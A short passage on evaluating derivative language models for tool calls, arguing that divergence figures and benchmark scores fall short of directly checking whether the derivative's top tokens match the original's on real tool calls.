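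A good divergence figure or general benchmark score can't prove that a derivative is sound for tool calls. The closest exception would be a derivative whose most likely token matched the original's at every position in a set of real tool calls, because at temperature 0 it would write the same calls, apart from numerical noise. But checking for that match is already a direct test on the user's own work. Felicio points out that counting changed tokens takes no more work than computing a divergence when both models can run on the task.
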